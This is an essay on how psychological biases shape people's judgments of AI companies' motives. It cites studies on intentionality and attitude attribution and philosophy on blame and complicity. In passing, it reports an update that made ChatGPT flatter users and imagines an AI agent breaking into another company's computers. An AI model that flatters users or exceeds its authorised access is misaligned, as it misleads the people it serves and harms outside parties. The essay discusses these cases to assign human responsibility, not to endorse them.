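METR can estimate how dangerous Anthropic's models are without knowing what anyone at the company wants, but most public criticism and praise of AI companies is about motives. Psychologists have found that people judge motives in ways that could mislead them about both companies they like and companies they distrust.

### A chairman who doesn't care

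Knobe (2003), in *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, asked 78 people in a Manhattan park to read one of two stories. In both, a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new programme will increase profits. The programme will also harm the environment in one story and help it in the other. Both times, the chairman answers that he doesn't care at all about the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The programme goes ahead and has the predicted effect.

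Of those who read about the harm, 82% said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally. Only 23% of those who read about the benefit said he had helped it intentionally. Knobe then tried a story about a lieutenant who wants to take a hill and doesn't care what happens to his soldiers. When the order sent soldiers into the line of fire, 77% said he had put them there intentionally, but when it moved them out of danger, only 30% said that was intentional. Across both experiments, people gave an average of 4.8 out of 6 for blame and 1.4 for praise.

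FORRT's *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, an entry in a database of repeated studies, lists two successful replications. The larger was part of *Many Labs 2*, in which Klein and colleagues (2018) tried to replicate 28 psychological findings. On a scale from 1 to 7, 7,982 people rated how intentional the side effect was, averaging 5.34 when it was harmful and 2.17 when it was helpful. However, an Iranian study with more varied stories, *سنجش تکرار پذیری اثر نوب*, did not find the effect.

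Some philosophers think people call the harm intentional only because they don't want to seem to excuse the chairman. Sytsma, Bishop and Schwenkler tested this in *Has the Side-Effect Effect been cancelled?* by asking 67 people to rank four statements, one of which blamed the chairman but denied that he had acted intentionally. Only 21% ranked that statement first, while 52% preferred the one that said he was to blame and had acted intentionally. Many people therefore seem to believe that he did act intentionally.

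Suppose a company releases a stronger model to make money, knowing that its rivals will speed up in response. Two people may agree on all the facts and still disagree about the company's intentions. Someone who thinks faster AI is dangerous will probably say the company accelerated the race intentionally, while someone who thinks faster AI will cure diseases sooner will probably say it only wanted to sell a product. The critic may be wrong that the company aimed to speed up its rivals, and the supporter may be too quick to treat a consequence the company foresaw as an accident.

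A company may also get little credit for safety it worked hard to achieve. Newman, Gorlin and Dhar (2014), in *When Going Green Backfires*, found that consumers were less likely to buy an environmentally friendly product if they thought the company had intended the benefit than if they thought it was unintended. Newman explains in Yale Alumni Magazine that people assume a company that improves one thing is taking something away from another. If customers think about AI in the same way, a developer has a reason to advertise a safer model as simply a more reliable one. Outsiders might then underestimate how much the developer cares about safety.

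### Essays written to order

*The Attribution of Attitudes* (Jones and Harris, 1967) studied how well people allow for pressure when judging someone's attitude. In the study, 51 students read a short essay for or against Fidel Castro's government in Cuba. Some learned that the writer had been free to choose a side, and others learned that an exam question had dictated the side. All the students then estimated the writer's real attitude on a scale from 10 (strongly against Castro) to 70 (strongly in favour).

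| | Essay for Castro | Essay against Castro | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Author chose the side** | 59.6 | 17.4 | 42.2 |
| **Exam question dictated the side** | 44.1 | 22.9 | 21.2 |

If an exam question tells everyone to defend Castro, his supporters and opponents will all defend him. The likelihood ratio is close to 1, so the difference in the bottom row should be close to zero. It was half as large as when the writer had a choice. Jones and Harris got almost the same result in a second experiment, where the essay was a speech for a college debate, even though the students agreed that the debater had very little choice. In *Many Labs 2*, 7,197 people read an essay on the death penalty by a student who had been told which side to take. They still estimated the writer's support for the death penalty at 10.98 out of 15 when the essay was in favour and 4.45 when it was against.

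The students may have been reasoning sensibly, because, as Jones and Harris pointed out, a fluent defence of Castro might suggest that its writer already knew the arguments and partly believed them. A Korean study by Park (2018) concluded that flaws in the method may explain part of the effect, but also found signs that people really do tend to read too much into behaviour.

A company facing competition has more choice than a student answering an exam question, because the company can refuse to race. Still, a critic may assume that a company is racing eagerly when it is doing so reluctantly. A supporter might likewise take a safety framework as evidence that a company cares about safety, when the company published it because a law was about to require one.

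Jones and Harris also found signs that students relied on their own opinions when the essay and the circumstances gave conflicting evidence about the writer's attitude. In the basic version of the second experiment, seven students read a pro-Castro speech that a debater had been required to write, and the correlation between their own attitudes and the ones they attributed to him was 0.93. Seven people are too few to prove much, but the same thing could happen with AI. Someone who thinks the danger is nonsense may assume that executives privately agree and are lying when they warn about it, while someone who is frightened of AI may find the same warnings obviously sincere.

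### Our side and theirs

People also attribute kinder motives to their own side. In *Motive attribution asymmetry for love vs. hate drives intractable conflict*, Waytz, Young and Ginges (2014) asked 285 American Democrats and Republicans why one of the parties engaged in conflict. People said their own party was motivated more by love of its own side (4.47) than by hatred of the other (3.63). For the opposing party, they rated hatred at 4.56 and love at 3.53. Israelis and Palestinians showed the same pattern when they explained each other's violence, although Palestinians rated love and hatred almost equally as motives for their own side.

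In the last of their five studies, Waytz and colleagues offered some Americans money for judging the other political party accurately. Participants who were offered no money attributed more hatred than love to the other party (5.27 to 3.89), while those who were offered money attributed slightly more love than hatred (4.70 to 4.35). The money may have made them think harder, or they may have guessed which answer the researchers would count as accurate.

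*The influence of perceived threat on the motive attribution asymmetry bias* (Hughes and Stewart, 2025) found that Americans who felt more threatened by the other party judged its motives more harshly, but did not judge their own party's any more kindly. People who think AI may kill their children have good reason to feel threatened, so they might see greed in an executive who is mainly afraid of a less careful rival. Employees can err in their own company's favor, attributing its speed to concern for humanity and a rival's speed to a desire for power.

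None of these studies was about AI companies, so they can only suggest what to watch for. The payment experiment suggests that before saying a company cares only about money, a critic could predict what it will do next, such as whether it will delay a model that fails a safety test, and later check the prediction.

### When people give a company a mind

Philosophers disagree about whether a company can have beliefs and aims of its own, but most other people seem comfortable with the idea. In *The Neural Bases of Directed and Spontaneous Mental State Attributions*, Jenkins, Dodell-Feder and colleagues (2014) gave 116 people at Yale short stories about organisations. In one, some members of a community association want punk at an event and others want classical music, so the association settles on classic rock. For stories like this, participants tended to say the organisation had a preference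 or a piece of knowledge that none of its members had.

People don't treat companies quite like human beings, though. *Corporations are Cyborgs* (2014) reports four experiments in which participants thought companies could have intentions but could not feel pain. As a result, they felt anger at a company that did wrong but little sympathy for one that was wronged. Participants attributed more feeling to Google when the researchers made it seem more human. An AI company whose chief executive writes long personal essays may benefit in the same way, even if it is no more careful than its rivals.

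Blaming a company can also draw attention away from the people who run it. According to *The Group-Member Mind Trade-Off*, the more people think of a group as having a mind, the less they think of its members as having minds. *Attributing Mind to Groups and Their Members on Two Dimensions* adds that people attribute more agency to a close-knit company than to its members, and the reverse for a loosely connected one. Someone who thinks of OpenAI as close-knit might explain a decision by saying "OpenAI wanted to win" and never ask which executives made it or who argued against it.

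### Blame without a bad aim

Critics usually accuse AI companies of risking other people's lives, which can be very wrong even if the companies hope no one is harmed. Hardly anyone thinks they want a catastrophe. Lawyers and philosophers distinguish several states of mind that can make someone blameworthy. The table applies them to an invented company that sells voice-cloning software, which scammers use to impersonate people's relatives.

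| State of mind | What happened at the company | What an accuser has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | It wanted the frauds to succeed, because swindlers buy subscriptions | Fraud was part of the plan |
| Foresight | It was practically certain that frauds would follow, but sold the software for other reasons | It knew what would happen |
| Recklessness | It knew there was a serious risk of fraud and took it without a good enough reason | It knew about the risk, and the risk was unjustified |
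| Negligence | Nobody thought about fraud, although a careful developer would have | What a careful developer would have done |

Blame doesn't require an intent to harm. We blame a driver who hits a child while reading a text message, even though the driver didn't mean to. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) summarises a theory by the psychologist Bertram Malle and his colleagues, in which how much we blame people for something they didn't intend depends on whether they had a duty to prevent it and whether they could have.

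Recklessness is the charge that best fits a company that warns of catastrophe from AI but builds it anyway. But knowingly taking a risk isn't always reckless. An ambulance driver who speeds may have a good reason, and a company offers a similar reason when it says its presence lowers the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 15%. If it sincerely believes those figures but should have known they were wrong, negligence is the better charge.

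Publishing its fears therefore makes a company easier to accuse of recklessness than one that never looks for danger and can say it didn't know. That would reward ignorance. Somewhat reassuringly, *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) found that people judged a developer who ignored safety tests for profit much like one who never ran any, although the comparison is imperfect because the AI also acted more independently in one of the stories. In any case, avoiding a test for fear of the result is closer to recklessness than to an innocent oversight.

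Negligence doesn't always require guesswork about what a careful company would do. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed that someone should take a precaution if it costs less than the harm it would prevent on average:

cost of the precaution < reduction in the chance of harm × size of the harm

Suppose a $2 million test would reduce the chance of a $1 billion loss from 1% to 0.5%. It would prevent $5 million of harm on average, so skipping it would be negligent. Comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent works well for voice fraud but badly for human extinction, because experts disagree widely about the probability of extinction and nobody can put a sensible price on it.

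Real cases can be hard to classify even when people agree on most of the facts. OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter users. The company says nobody clearly identified the problem, which looks like negligence. Its employees say managers heard a specific warning and went ahead, which looks more like recklessness.

### Does a bad motive make an act wrong?

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon argued in *Moral Dimensions* (2008) that whether an act is permissible usually depends on the reasons for and against it, not on the person's motive. The motive affects what Scanlon called the meaning of the act, which is roughly what it shows about the person's attitude to others. If a man saves a drowning child only for the reward, he has done the right thing, but his motive reflects poorly on his attitude to the child.

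By this reasoning, a company that withholds a dangerous model only to embarrass a rival is right to withhold it, although a government would be unwise to trust the company next time. A company that puts the public in unjustified danger does wrong even if it sincerely hopes to cure cancer.

Judith Jarvis Thomson had earlier defended a similar view. She imagined a pilot who asks whether he may bomb a town that contains both a munitions factory and a children's hospital. She thought it would be absurd to tell him that the answer depends on what he would intend. He needs to know about the factory, the hospital and the war, and looking into his own mind won't help.

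Other philosophers think intention can make the difference. They defend the doctrine of double effect, which says that causing harm as a side effect is sometimes permissible when causing the same harm on purpose would be wrong. A pilot may be allowed to bomb the factory knowing that some civilians will die, but not to kill the same number of civilians to terrify the rest. Warren Quinn argued that someone who aims at harm uses the victims for his own purposes. Scanlon replied that terror bombing is wrong because frightening a population is not the kind of advantage that can justify killing civilians, whatever the pilot intends. He accepted that intention affects permissibility in some other cases.

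Many people's judgments fit double effect, at least partly. In *Many Labs 2*, 71% thought it was permissible to divert a runaway train so that it killed one person instead of five, but only 17% thought it was permissible to push a man in front of the train. In another pair of stories, someone diverts the train in both versions. 
Of those surveyed, 64% thought this was permissible when something other than the man's body stopped the train, and 53% when his body did. So the distinction between aiming at a death and foreseeing it seems to matter to people, but much less than the pushing example suggests. We can't use these surveys to determine which philosophers are right.

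The two views differ on a company that lobbies for a good safety law purely to ruin its smaller competitors. A follower of Scanlon would probably say the lobbying is permissible but reveals an ugly attitude, while an opponent could say the lobbying is wrong because it aims to ruin the competitors.

The disagreement matters less for the more serious accusation, that companies are risking a catastrophe they don't want. Even the doctrine of double effect permits a harmful side effect only if there is a good enough reason to accept it. On either view, the critic has to show that the risk is unjustified, and can do this without knowing the company's motive.

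### Should outsiders judge motives at all?

A good reason to judge a company's motives is that they help people predict what it will do when no rule applies. Oda suggests in *Is the Knobe Effect due to Error Management?* that prediction may be one function of attributing intentions. A law can require a company to test its models for biological weapons risks, but it can't list every danger that a new model might create. Managers who care about safety have a reason to look for dangers that the law doesn't mention.

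Trust also depends on motives. Scanlon argues that blaming someone means changing one's relationship with them because of the attitude they have shown. For example, a regulator might inspect a company more often, or a researcher might turn down a job there, even if the company has broken no law.

The main argument against judging motives is that the evidence is usually too weak, because companies with very different motives could produce the same research and products. Judging motives can also do harm. If observers reward companies for seeming to care, companies will spend more on the safety work that observers notice, and a moving essay is easier to notice than a well-protected server.

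Good motives can also become an excuse. Karpf, who doesn't doubt Amodei's sincerity, warns that good intentions "are easily warped in utterly predictable ways". He thinks it would be a mistake to let the AI industry design its own regulation, even if its leaders mean well. He cites Lina Khan, a former head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who says the commission could enforce rules much more aggressively and hold companies liable for the harm their products do. Rules about conduct apply whether or not executives are sincere, so nobody has to judge their motives to enforce them.

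Karpf is right where a rule can describe the dangerous act and an inspector can check for it. But governments can't yet write such rules for every decision about an unreleased model, so someone has to be trusted with the rest. It is fair to consider motives when deciding whom to trust and how closely to watch them, but motives are a poor substitute for evidence that a company did something wrong.

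### The people who work there

Kokotajlo told Mills that researchers who work on scaling AI are doing something wrong. Many of them could answer that the company would hire someone else. In *Complicity* (2000), the philosopher Christopher Kutz argued that this kind of excuse is not enough. He held that people who knowingly take part in a joint project are accountable for what the group does, even if it would have done the same without them. He discussed the Allied bombing of Dresden, in which so many airmen took part that hardly any of them made a difference alone.

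In 1973, Bernard Williams described George, an unemployed chemist with a family to support. George is offered a job developing chemical and biological weapons, which he opposes. If he refuses, the job will go to someone who will do the work with more enthusiasm. On consequences alone, George should accept. Williams objected that this reasoning treats George's deepest convictions as one more item in the calculation. An AI researcher who is worried about safety and takes a job to keep out someone less worried is in much the same position, and reasonable people can disagree about whether that is the right choice.

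A safety researcher doesn't share the blame for a danger merely because they work for the company that creates it. But their work can have effects they didn't want. Suppose a new filter halves the harm a model does to the average user, so the company releases the model to three times as many people. The total harm rises by half. The researcher who built the filter bears some responsibility if they could foresee this and said nothing. If they objected and managers overruled them, the managers bear most of it.

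Someone who builds a product they believe is harmful has a weaker defence, because they contribute directly to harm they expect. How much we should blame them depends on what else they could have done. A sought-after researcher can usually refuse a project or find another job. A junior employee whose visa depends on the job may be unable to do either, though they can still report the problem or ask to do other work.

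One person's guilt doesn't have to reduce another's. If two managers both approve a release they know is reckless, each is fully to blame for approving it, and the company can be to blame as well. Yet people often treat blame as a fixed amount to share out. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* found that participants judged the human user of an AI less severely once the story also included a developer.

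People may also unfairly blame whoever was closest to the accident. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls this person's position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. If an AI agent breaks into another company's computers, the engineer on duty is easy to identify, but the executives who set the deadline and decided how much freedom to give the agent may deserve more of the blame.

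### What a fair accusation has to say

A fair accusation begins with a specific act. A critic could say that, according to Fortune, OpenAI promised compute to its superalignment team and then repeatedly refused it chips. That is fairer than saying "OpenAI doesn't care about safety," which doesn't name an act.

The critic should then say what else OpenAI could have done. If its compute tripled each year, the promised chips would have been only about 8% of the total by May 2024, so it could probably have supplied more of them without giving up most of its other research. The critic should also describe the pressures on OpenAI, which had a very popular product to run and rivals trying to catch up.

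The next step is to consider explanations that would make the company look better. OpenAI's managers may have doubted that the team could use more chips well, or may have given compute to other people doing similar research. If the critic still thinks these explanations are unlikely, the accusation is that OpenAI did not treat a public promise about safety as binding when chips were scarce. This is narrower than saying that OpenAI doesn't care, and much harder to dismiss.

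Praise should meet the same standard. Anyone who cites Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms as proof of good character should also mention the customers and admirers the company stood to gain, and say what later conduct would change their mind.

The critic of OpenAI should also say what evidence would change their mind. Records of the team's requests for chips, with the reasons for each refusal, would be a good start. If the records showed that the chips went to other researchers working on the same problem, the critic should withdraw the accusation.
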